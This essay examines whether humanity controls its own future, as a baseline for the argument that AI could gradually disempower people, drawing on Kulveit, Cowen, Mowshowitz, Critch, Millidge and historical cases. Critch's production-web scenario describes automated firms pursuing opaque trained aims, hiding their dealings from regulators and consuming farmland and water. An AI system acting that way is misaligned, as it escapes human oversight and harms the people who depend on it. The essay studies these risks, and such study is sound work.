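# Does humanity control its own future today? The baseline behind worries about gradual disempowerment by AI

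## The gradual disempowerment argument and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society that happens as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Older accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve a seizure of power, in which a system becomes far more capable than people and outmanoeuvres them. In gradual disempowerment, a bank, a ministry and a film studio each hand a little more of their work and judgement to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply. After enough of these steps, people have little say in how society runs.

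Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument in January 2025 in a long paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later presented an eleven-page version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning. By then, the economist Tyler Cowen had replied to the long paper in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He considered the argument one of the smarter ones around but was far from convinced, and asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?"

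The objection is that markets, rivalry between states and slow changes in customs and beliefs already determine civilization's course without anyone directing it, so AI would take no real control away. This objection has force because a loss of control has to be measured against a baseline level and kind of human control, and if that baseline is close to nothing, there is not much to lose.

### How the argument runs

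The long paper rests on six claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and commented on each in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

The argument starts from the large systems in which people take part, chiefly the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues call these systems "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they mostly reward and produce what people want. (AI researchers usually use "aligned" for a machine that does what its makers or users intend, but here it describes whole institutions.) Kulveit and colleagues add that nothing guarantees this alignment and that two things maintain it.

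People influence institutions in two ways. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is human dependence: institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers or believers, so they have reason to serve them. A government that lives on income tax has to keep its taxpayers alive and willing to work, whatever its ministers think of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

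If AI does the work better than people, institutions no longer depend on people. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. People also have less deliberate control over institutions they no longer staff, because they have fewer ways to influence them. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI would pursue that reward more effectively than human staff did.

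Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. Competitive selection, in which practices or organizations spread because they outcompete others, is enough to cause it. Decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who give in displace those who resist.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on one system to protect them in another, for example by voting for laws that keep humans in jobs, because the pressures spread between systems. Companies that profit from replacing staff will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and the friendlier rules will earn them more money to spend this way. States may use AI to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. If people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, they end up unable to command resources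 or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues class that as an existential catastrophe and say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

Mowshowitz accepts nearly all of this and makes explicit that the AI systems need not disobey, revolt or conspire. They need only run with less and less supervision, because owners who insist on checking every decision lose to owners who don't. Mowshowitz also gives more weight than the paper does to people's capacity to make trouble. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive, productive and fit to fight, and have risked rebellion if they went too far. "Gradual" is a relative term, since one summary that Mowshowitz cites, by Benjamin Todd, allows for the process to take five to ten years.

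### How much control the argument grants to people now

In the six claims, human action influences the large systems, and these systems "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". This is a more modest starting point than a humanity in charge of its own affairs, which is where the objection suggests the argument began. Kulveit and colleagues narrow the claim further in a footnote. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that examines the footnote closely, they say only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it, and they disclaim any view that the systems satisfy people entirely or are just.

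The paper's opening summary is less guarded. It includes the phrase "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization", and a reader may fairly ask who "we" are and when we had that control. Cowen's question applies to that phrase but mostly not to the numbered claims.

The argument also uses two different measures. Kulveit and colleagues describe the present in terms of how well systems satisfy people and the feared future in terms of how much influence people have over them, which leaves the size of the drop uncertain even for a reader who accepts every step. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, shows how far the two measures can diverge. It says some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and control. People there would be highly satisfied but have almost no influence. The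 reverse is also possible, since a people can govern itself badly.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's systems are fairly aligned to begin with. It asks how Kulveit and colleagues established this, and whether the public's compliance is evidence of alignment or shows only that the public cannot do otherwise. The essayist suspects that the decline began before AI and cites American schooling, media and government as signs of it. For instance, the share of adults in the United States at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. That figure bears on how well citizens can judge and correct their institutions, but it is much weaker evidence of whether those institutions deliver what citizens want, and it comes from one country. Still, the challenge is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues assert that the systems are "fairly aligned" without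 showing it. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports their argument, also thinks it relies too heavily on the word "broadly". He says that existing systems often do a terrible job and get by because rich societies have a large surplus to waste.

None of this refutes the argument, which requires only that people now have something they would later lose. But what that something is determines how bad the loss would be and whether anyone could notice it happening.

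### Influence, direction and collective control

When a restaurant fills up, each table raises its voice to be heard over the others, until everyone is shouting. The diners have influence over the noise, meaning that the outcome would have been different if they had wanted or done something else. If they had all spoken softly, the room would be quiet. But they lack direction, which means that the outcome moves towards what people want rather than merely reacting to what they do. Nobody wanted to shout, and every attempt to be heard made the noise worse.

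Now somebody asks the owner to speak to each table. The diners agree to talk more quietly, and the noise falls to a level they like. They have gained collective control, which is influence and direction that people hold together over an outcome that none of them settles alone. One diner whispering would have changed nothing. They needed only a temporary agreement and someone to remind them of it. They have hardly become a collective agent, a group that can form aims, make decisions and act on them as a unit, since they have no committee and will never meet again.

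Even when nobody complains, the owner pays for carpets and heavy curtains to reduce the noise, because the restaurant needs customers to come back. This dependence on customers protects timid diners as well as bold ones. Suppose the restaurant later comes to earn nearly all its money from delivery orders. Diners can still complain when the curtains wear out, but the owner doesn't replace them because the business no longer needs those diners.

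### Competition that nobody wants

The shouting diners are in what Scott Alexander calls a multipolar trap in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest follow or drop out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

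The purest example is an invented country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. The shocks benefit no one, but no citizen can safely stop. Alexander's real examples include arms races, in which each state pays for weapons because its neighbours do. Another is the spread of farming, which on this account displaced foraging because farmers outcompeted foragers, whether or not farmers lived better.

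Alexander names four restraints that keep competition from making life uniformly dreadful. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that competition slackens. Sometimes physical limits intervene, as when a slave-owner finds that starving slaves do less work. People can also coordinate through laws, customs and the means to enforce them. The restraint that matters most here is that many competitions happen to reward satisfying human wants. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let the quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. Alexander then supposes that somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply. The plantation dismisses the pickers, and the pressure to look after them disappears. This example, from 2014, already contains the central step of the 2025 argument.

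Alexander is alarmed that no one is in control. He argues that technology keeps eroding the restraints on competition, and *Meditations on Moloch* ends by hoping for a "gardener", a superhuman intelligence with human values and enough power to end the competition for good. Such a drastic remedy is warranted only if the traps are as hard to escape as he describes. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that they look that way because Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that decency can win if people are, say, 95% selfish.

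Cowen finds it reassuring that no one is in control. He notes that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person because collusion is difficult. AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to collude much, so he expects checks and balances to persist. Mowshowitz answers that the paper never relied on collusion. He argues that rivalry among AI systems makes matters worse because no AI would then be able to protect people even if it wanted to, much as checks and balances among humans have done little for monkeys.

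Mowshowitz is right about what the paper relies on. The coffee plantation example helps show where the larger disagreement lies. Competition among plantations protected the pickers for as long as the owners needed pickers. Cowen is reassured by a long record of competition among parties who needed people, but it is an open question how much of that record applies to parties who don't need them.

### Three versions of the objection

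"Humans were never in control" can mean at least three things, and each of them strikes the argument in a different place.

The objection can mean that humanity cannot control its future because it is not a collective agent and makes no decisions. This no-agent version disputes the idea of a "we" who supposedly stand to lose control of "our own civilization". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further, saying that bundles of ideas, including patriotism, already drive the development of AI to a large extent, and that people close to the work partly deceive themselves about how much control they have and who the "we" is.

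Mowshowitz concedes that no single body was ever in charge. Human preferences and decisions, though weighted very unequally, were still the main influence on outcomes, and systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down or were replaced. Similarly, the diners in the restaurant influence the noise even though they are not an organized group. This kind of influence is enough to support the six claims, since none of them requires humanity to be an agent. But it gives no reason to hope that humanity will step in to prevent disempowerment. If people cannot act as a unit, they will also struggle to agree on keeping human beings in the loop, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried partly because such agreement is difficult. Anyone who accepts the no-agent version therefore needs some other reason to stay calm.

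The objection can also mean that people's choices barely affect where things end up. In this no-influence version, elections and purchases change the details, while technology and competition determine the long run. The company Mechanize has argued something close to this about technology. A comment on the LessWrong post *There is no red line* outlines a history that makes this view tempting. In it, people first foraged at the mercy of drought and disease, then farmed under bullies who charged heavily for protection, and now have more freedom, at least on paper, but use it to click on screens. This version disputes the argument's opening claim, that human action influences the large systems, and therefore also disputes that votes and purchases can keep those systems in line.

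How much the objection weakens the argument depends on whose choices are meant and how quickly those choices are supposed to take effect. In a liberal democracy, a bare majority that wants one company to shut one data centre cannot count on getting its way, because the law protects the company. A large majority that cared a great deal could probably get a law passed if legislators feared for their seats, but this kind of influence is slow and unevenly spread.

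*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, accepts that most people might lose out but doubts that everyone would. Some people would still own capital and collect the income from it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI systems to warn them. If researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, the notes put the disempowerment of all humans at roughly a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's guess, which the notes themselves call rough. Still, humanity as a whole could keep influence that nearly every individual had lost, so a baseline has to specify whose influence it counts.

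The no-influence version doesn't refute the argument's other support, which is that institutions still need people, even if votes and purchases have little effect. Mowshowitz uses this point against Cowen. Suppose that humans were never in charge, and that outcomes suited them because incentives rewarded satisfying them. AI then removes those incentives, and nothing replaces them. On this reading, a low baseline of deliberate control makes the prospect worse, because the less people steer outcomes, the more they depend on being needed.

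Finally, the objection can mean that AI would only continue an old process. Companies already flout laws, a few people already hold most of the power, and competition has pressured people for millennia. This version conflicts with the claim that it would be a break with the past if institutions stopped depending on humans. Kulveit and colleagues allow for some continuity, since they expect AI to worsen bad incentives that already exist. Sympathetic readers disagree about how much continuity there would be. In one online exchange, a participant leaned towards continuity and described Duvenaud as stressing that things change once humans become redundant.

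Duvenaud has also offered a precedent, the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly had no part in the giant new source of wealth that emerged. The example shows that a group can lose its position without anyone seizing power. A commenter on the paper has also used it to argue that such a loss need not hurt, since individual aristocrats did not necessarily live any worse as their class declined. But the aristocracy lost its position to other people, in a society that still needed people of every class. The precedent therefore cannot show what happens when people are no longer needed, which is the point in dispute.

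Even if AI would only continue an existing decline, that is no reason for calm. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* holds that this decline is well under way and concludes that people will therefore come to depend on AI faster and more deeply. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Cowen credits with noticing years ago that nobody was in control, worries about where culture is drifting even apart from AI.

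*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, which applies to all three versions. It questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI reduces human control, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. In the terms above, direction could rise while human effort fell. A reply in the discussion under the notes is that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, the competitive pressures remain. If it means that the AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the problem disappears by definition.

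Cowen puts the baseline lower than the argument supposes, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, in effect puts it higher. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, argue over it and mobilise. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. If Jedlička is right, people have a good deal of control to lose, so the objection fails. But they will also use that control to resist, which makes gradual disempowerment less likely. Jedlička offers the historical parallels as aids to thought, not proof, and all of them come from periods when the people who resisted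 could also withhold their work.

### Four questions for any case

Put so generally, the dispute has no end. Particular episodes are easier to judge, and four questions bring out what each one shows.

1. Was there a shared aim?
2. Did the outcome depend on it?
3. Could people correct the course?
4. If nobody aimed at the result, what tied it to human needs?

A shared aim need not be unanimous, but it has to exist before the result. Otherwise, any outcome will look chosen in hindsight. The version of the objection that says humanity is not an agent is weaker in cases where a large group did form an aim and act on it.

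It is harder to establish whether the outcome depended on the aim, because a group can want something that was going to happen anyway. The test is what would have happened if people had wanted something else. The usual rival explanations are costs, technology and the interests of a powerful few, and the no-influence version becomes more plausible whenever one of them is enough to explain the outcome.

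Correction belongs on the list because control is exercised over time. Diners who quiet a room and then find the silence awkward can start talking again. A group that gets its way once but can't undo a mistake has less control than a group that gets the same first result and can keep adjusting.

The last question applies where nobody was steering. If outcomes were tied to what people wanted because an institution needed people, then machines that replace people would remove that tie, and the nothing-new version of the objection would be hard to defend. If the tie was something else, such as people still having money to spend or a law still binding, it may last longer. The market economy is the clearest example, since no one aims at its overall result and yet shops stock things that people want.

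## The market economy: production that follows spending

Nobody decides what a market economy as a whole should make, yet the shops are usually full. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how this happens. The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people in it. A shipper knows which steamers have empty holds this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. A central planner would have to gather these facts before they went out of date. Many would be lost in the process, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

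Prices let people respond to events they know nothing about. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, so the users of those materials also adjust. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know what happened. Hayek compares a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

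Hayek thought it an advantage that nobody directs this process. He saw the problem as "how to dispense with the need of conscious control", since no single mind could hold all the knowledge that a market uses. People still plan in a market, but each plans their own affairs. Nobody designed the price system either; people stumbled on it and learned to use it. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had argued more generally, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The objection that humans were never in control relies on his point that nobody designed these institutions, but he also grants people influence, since their actions produce the institutions.

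A market has no shared aim, so whether humanity controls it depends on what ties its results to human needs and whether people can correct those results. In Hayek's account, the results are tied to human needs because people do the buying and also hold the knowledge that production relies on. He wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot" because practically everyone knows something useful that others don't. But the mechanism would work just as well if the man on the spot were a machine. Software that tracks empty cargo holds and idle equipment can respond to the price of tin too, probably faster than a person. A market could therefore keep coordinating production as Hayek described long after people had stopped contributing knowledge to it.

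### What spending controls

Consumers steer production by paying for some things and not others, and a person with twice as much to spend has about twice the effect. Workers also have some influence over employers because they can turn down a job or leave it. Even if nobody directs the economy as a whole, owners often have more power than workers inside the workplace. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli (2026) lists the standing radical republican criticism of capitalism, that ownership lets some people control the labour of others, who must accept this in order to live.

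A hypothetical economy shows how much consumers' influence depends on their income. It produces 100 units of goods a year, priced at 1 each. Workers receive 60, owners receive 40, and everybody spends all they get. Workers spend half their income (30) on food and owners spend a tenth (4), for a total of 34. Then machines raise output to 1,000 units. Workers still receive 60, and owners receive the other 940. If prices and habits stay the same, workers still spend 30 on food and owners now spend 94, for a total of 124.

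| | At the start | After growth, constant prices | After growth, no extra food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Workers' share of spending | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Spending on food | 34 | 124 | 124 |
| Price of a unit of food | 1 | 1 | 3.65 |
| Food that workers get | 30 | 30 | 8.2 |

At constant prices, the workers eat as well as they did before, but they have lost influence over what the economy makes. Suppose they halve their spending on food and buy something else. At the start, this would have cut total spending on food by 44%. After the growth, it cuts the total by 12%, and farmers respond more to the owners.

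Welfare may therefore rise even while control falls. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) expects something like this. Almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

The effect of losing share depends on what people want to buy. The workers can still buy 60 units of ordinary goods with their 60, so they can get the shoes they like whatever the owners are buying. They lose out where the result depends on who spends more, as with building land or political advertising.

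The comfortable result also depends on the supply of food growing with demand. Suppose farmland can't expand, and the economy can still grow only 34 units of food. Spending of 124 on 34 units pushes the price up to about 3.65, and the workers' 30 now buys 8.2 units, barely a quarter of what they used to eat. They would give up other things to buy food, but even their whole income would buy only about 13 units, because the owners would still be spending 94. This could happen even if the owners didn't eat more, since they might want the land for data centres or solar farms. Energy could run short in the same way, and Millidge names it as a resource that people might be priced out of.

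### How far workers' share has fallen

Real economies have moved towards the example, though nowhere near as far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines the labour share as the ratio of what a sector pays for labour to the value of what it produces. In the United States it stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes, and fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics series was 1.6% lower than a year earlier.

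A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of national income, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

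AI explains little of this so far. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas, and says automation and potentially AI have added to it more recently. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, although he saw signs of it replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors.

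The figures give some support to the view that AI would only continue an old process, since businesses were already spending a smaller share of their income on human work. But they do not show humans losing ground to machines, because the money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who are also people, and many workers own shares through a pension. The shift has changed which people's spending influences what is produced.

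### Overruling prices

Governments can override the market when they want something badly enough. American factories made more than three million passenger cars in 1941. Early in 1942 the government halted production for civilians, and by 1943 the industry was making almost no cars because it had turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Many people still wanted a car and could afford one, so consumer spending would not have caused this change. A government with wide public support redirected the industry within months, then let it return to making cars after the war.

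This is good evidence that people can correct the course of an economy that nobody normally steers. But it took a world war, and a country at war has an obvious goal. The government also gave its orders to companies full of people, many of whom shared that goal. It depended on them as workers and soldiers, so it had to keep them fed and reasonably willing.

### Companies that nobody quite controls

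A company can own property and sign contracts, and it may outlive everyone who founded it. It pursues profit whether or not any particular employee cares about profit. Companies could therefore be seen as artificial agents that took over the economy long ago. If they are already beyond human control, AI would merely replace one kind of artificial agent with another.

Part of this description also applies to shareholders. Millidge points out that they have little control over the businesses they own. Managers know far more about how a business is run and care about that one company, while an investor with stakes in hundreds has little reason to study any of them. In practice, ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses.

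Still, the managers who escape shareholders' control are human, and so are the people who carry out their decisions. To dump poison in a river, a company needs somebody to open the valve. That person can refuse, tell a newspaper or find another job. These checks are often weak, since employees need their wages and most do as they are told, and companies have done a great deal of harm despite these checks. But a company that relies on people has to keep enough of them willing, a constraint that an automated company doesn't face. Millidge expects companies created by AI agents to be more unified than human ones and to move faster than their human overseers can follow, so people might still own them on paper long after losing control of them.

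### A web of automated firms

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines how an economy could get to that point. Technology companies start selling a management assistant, a program that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff for them, and firms that don't use it this way fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, and one of them develops an assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers with machines and given the workers very generous retirement packages. Critch calls the result a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

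At first, people benefit greatly because the web sells them all sorts of goods at very low prices. The low prices also make it hard to bring a competition case against the web, since such cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Regulators struggle to follow what the firms are doing because they no longer use banks run by humans and leave no paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the web is well defended and people rely on it for their basic needs. It then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

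The production web story follows the same course as the invented economy above, with plenty at first and scarcity later, but the two differ in who does the spending. The owners in the invented economy are people, so human wants still direct production, even if only a few people's wants count. In the production web, firms increasingly produce for other firms.

Critch retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract more of the firms and boom, until the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch concludes that the pressure to produce matters more than which firm or machine takes which step, so repairing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough.

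Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, he soon catches up, and the group gets there no matter who is in front. Sometimes the easiest way to keep one person out of the restaurant is to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else. So Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure, make dealings between firms more cooperative, and give AI systems better aims. That would take the kind of collective control the government had in 1942.

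Critch describes a scenario without estimating how likely it is, and its weak point is the role of the shareholders. A firm whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals, and it isn't obvious when such a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders. Critch's firms do so because they pursue opaque aims left over from their training. If owners could reliably get what they wanted, the production web would be a very rich economy run for its owners.

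### Would owning capital keep people in charge?

Some people could live off their property and keep their influence after machines had taken over the work, according to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any work a person can.) At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy, because gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care more about their work than their pay. But anyone who can afford the computers can run copies of a gifted AI. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose most of their leverage, which comes from their labour.

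L Rudolf L expects the people who own a lot when this happens to keep their advantage permanently. In the best case, the world would resemble a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would be comfortable, but hardly anyone could move up. Institutions would also have less reason to care about people, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to remove. In a later note, L Rudolf L said that this was the main point, and that many readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, when it also includes physical capital such as factories. One objection in the essay's LessWrong discussion is that large companies with far more money and talent do not reliably beat upstarts today, and L Rudolf L has not shown why that should change.

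Millidge doubts that even the owners would keep control. Like Duvenaud, Millidge points to the landowning aristocrats who lost their position in the Industrial Revolution, and explains why owning most of the capital failed to protect them. Their wealth was in land, and suddenly factories and railways earned far more. Diversifying would not have saved them, since most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. They also could not charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they understood farming but did not know what a factory might earn.

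Fast growth makes these losses add up. Suppose existing owners capture 99% of the value in each round of growth and newcomers get 1%. Each round's newcomers are among the existing owners in the next, so the original owners' share keeps shrinking and halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of the value. If they captured exactly half, the original owners' share would drop below 1% after seven rounds. The original owners may still be getting richer, because the economy is growing so quickly.

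Other writers expect the distribution of wealth to stay the same or become more concentrated. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander restates the argument that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return and nobody gains on anybody else. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. If that pattern persists, ownership will become increasingly concentrated, which will matter more once most income comes from capital.

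These forecasts disagree about which owners will win, but whether humanity as a whole loses its share depends on whether AI systems can own property. The industrialists who displaced the landowners were people, so that change left humanity's share intact. For the share to shrink in the way Millidge describes, the newcomers have to be independent AI agents that keep what they earn. Millidge admits that there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, malicious people or a gradual increase in autonomy. If the law stopped AI systems from owning anything, and people could enforce it, most of Millidge's argument would be about wealth moving between people.

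The problem of weak shareholders would remain, however. A comment on *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* suggests how owners might lose out without violence or theft. A few nobles could have made the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lost everything through legal procedures. The same could happen to human shareholders who rely on AI to read their contracts.

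A reply to Millidge in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* questions whether losing control to AI would be so bad. It suggests that people who regard AI agents as deserving successors, much as they regard their children, need not mind a peaceful handover. The reply does not dispute that control would pass, only whether that would be a loss. It also notes that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest, which weakens the hope that human owners will stick together.

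Most people own very little, so they would keep their influence only if somebody gave them a share. In the invented economy, the state would have to move 540 a year from owners to workers to restore the workers' 60% of spending. The owners would still have 400, ten times what they started with. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of doing this by how much control they give people over the capital itself. A basic income gives people money to spend, but they control the machines only through their votes. A state investment fund can also act as a shareholder, and citizens who hold their own shares can vote them without going through the state. As the most extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that can turn off some of the machines, so that people could withdraw capital as strikers withdraw labour.

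The argument for such a drastic measure is that a state might stop paying people it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. That is evidence that a state can keep supporting people after it stops needing their work. But the elderly worked for most of their lives, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had to support a population in which hardly anyone was useful. L Rudolf L suspects that states have treated people well since the Industrial Revolution partly because they needed educated workers and prosperous customers to keep up with other states.

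## Japan and the pressure of military competition

Rivalry between states can push a government into changes it would otherwise refuse. Japan is a good example of how hard this pressure is to resist, because its rulers had almost no military rivals for two centuries and then faced several at once.

In 1543, a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two matchlock muskets from the traders and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). Warlords fighting one another across the country quickly adopted the new weapon. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30% of the forces Japan sent to invade Korea.

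Guns were only part of what remade Japan, however. *Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) tests whether guns or stronger governments transformed warfare in Europe and Japan, using the known date when guns reached Japan. If guns were the cause, large and disciplined infantry armies should have appeared there well after 1543. If stronger government was the cause, the change should have begun earlier, since only a ruler with money and authority can gather and drill thousands of foot soldiers. Morillo finds that it began earlier. The warlords were already building effective local governments to survive against one another, and guns suited the armies these governments could raise.

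The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1867. To prevent more civil wars, they restricted gunmaking, required the regional lords to spend long periods in the capital, Edo, and kept the lords' wives and heirs there as hostages. They also limited foreign contact, and by 1641 they had expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders to an artificial island at Nagasaki, though some trade with China and Korea continued.

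### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then did what no other country has done by turning away from guns. According to a summary of the book in Kirkus Reviews (1979), Japanese firearms had arguably been ahead of Europe's, and the turn away from them came after 1637 and lasted more than 200 years. Perrin took this as evidence that people can reverse a technology, a hopeful thought for readers afraid of nuclear weapons. He also thought it proved that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilized life. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but did not think it proved this at all.

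Japanese historians reject the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings, many of them from local gun registers. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 firearms, while the domain's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting in 1745 and 586 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor promptly gave them back. The authorities cared more about who carried swords, because swords marked a person's class.

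The Japanese largely stopped shooting at each other. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither side would use guns against the other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. This was a kind of collective control that lasted for generations, although fear helped sustain it. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water.

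A weaker version of Perrin's claim also holds up. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made thousands of guns a year in the 1650s but at most a few hundred by about 1700. The Japanese knew of flintlocks from 1643 but never widely adopted them in place of the less advanced matchlock. Japan could let its weapons age because the shoguns had ended the wars at home and no foreign power was threatening to invade. In ending those wars, the shoguns resembled the "gardener" that Alexander hopes for, a power strong enough to end a competition. But they did so for their own benefit, and they had no power to end military competition outside Japan.

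### What the Meiji government could choose

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate agreed the next year. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from the jurisdiction of its courts. The shogun's opponents in the powerful domains of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to drive the foreigners out. British ships bombarded Satsuma's main city in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains turned to buying Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate in the name of the emperor Meiji.

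The new government did much of what its founders had once opposed. It abolished the domains in 1871, opened the first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. Most of its leaders were samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, yet conscription ended that class's special claim to military service. In 1876 the government stopped paying samurai stipends and, as Enomoto recounts, restricted the open carrying of swords to soldiers, police and other authorized users. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and a mostly conscript army defeated them.

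Without the foreign threat, it is hard to explain why a ruling class would dismantle its own privileges. Still, Japan's leaders made real choices about how to modernize. They modelled the army first on France's and later on Prussia's, and the navy on Britain's. They delayed a constitution until 1889 and wrote it so that the emperor appeared to grant it.

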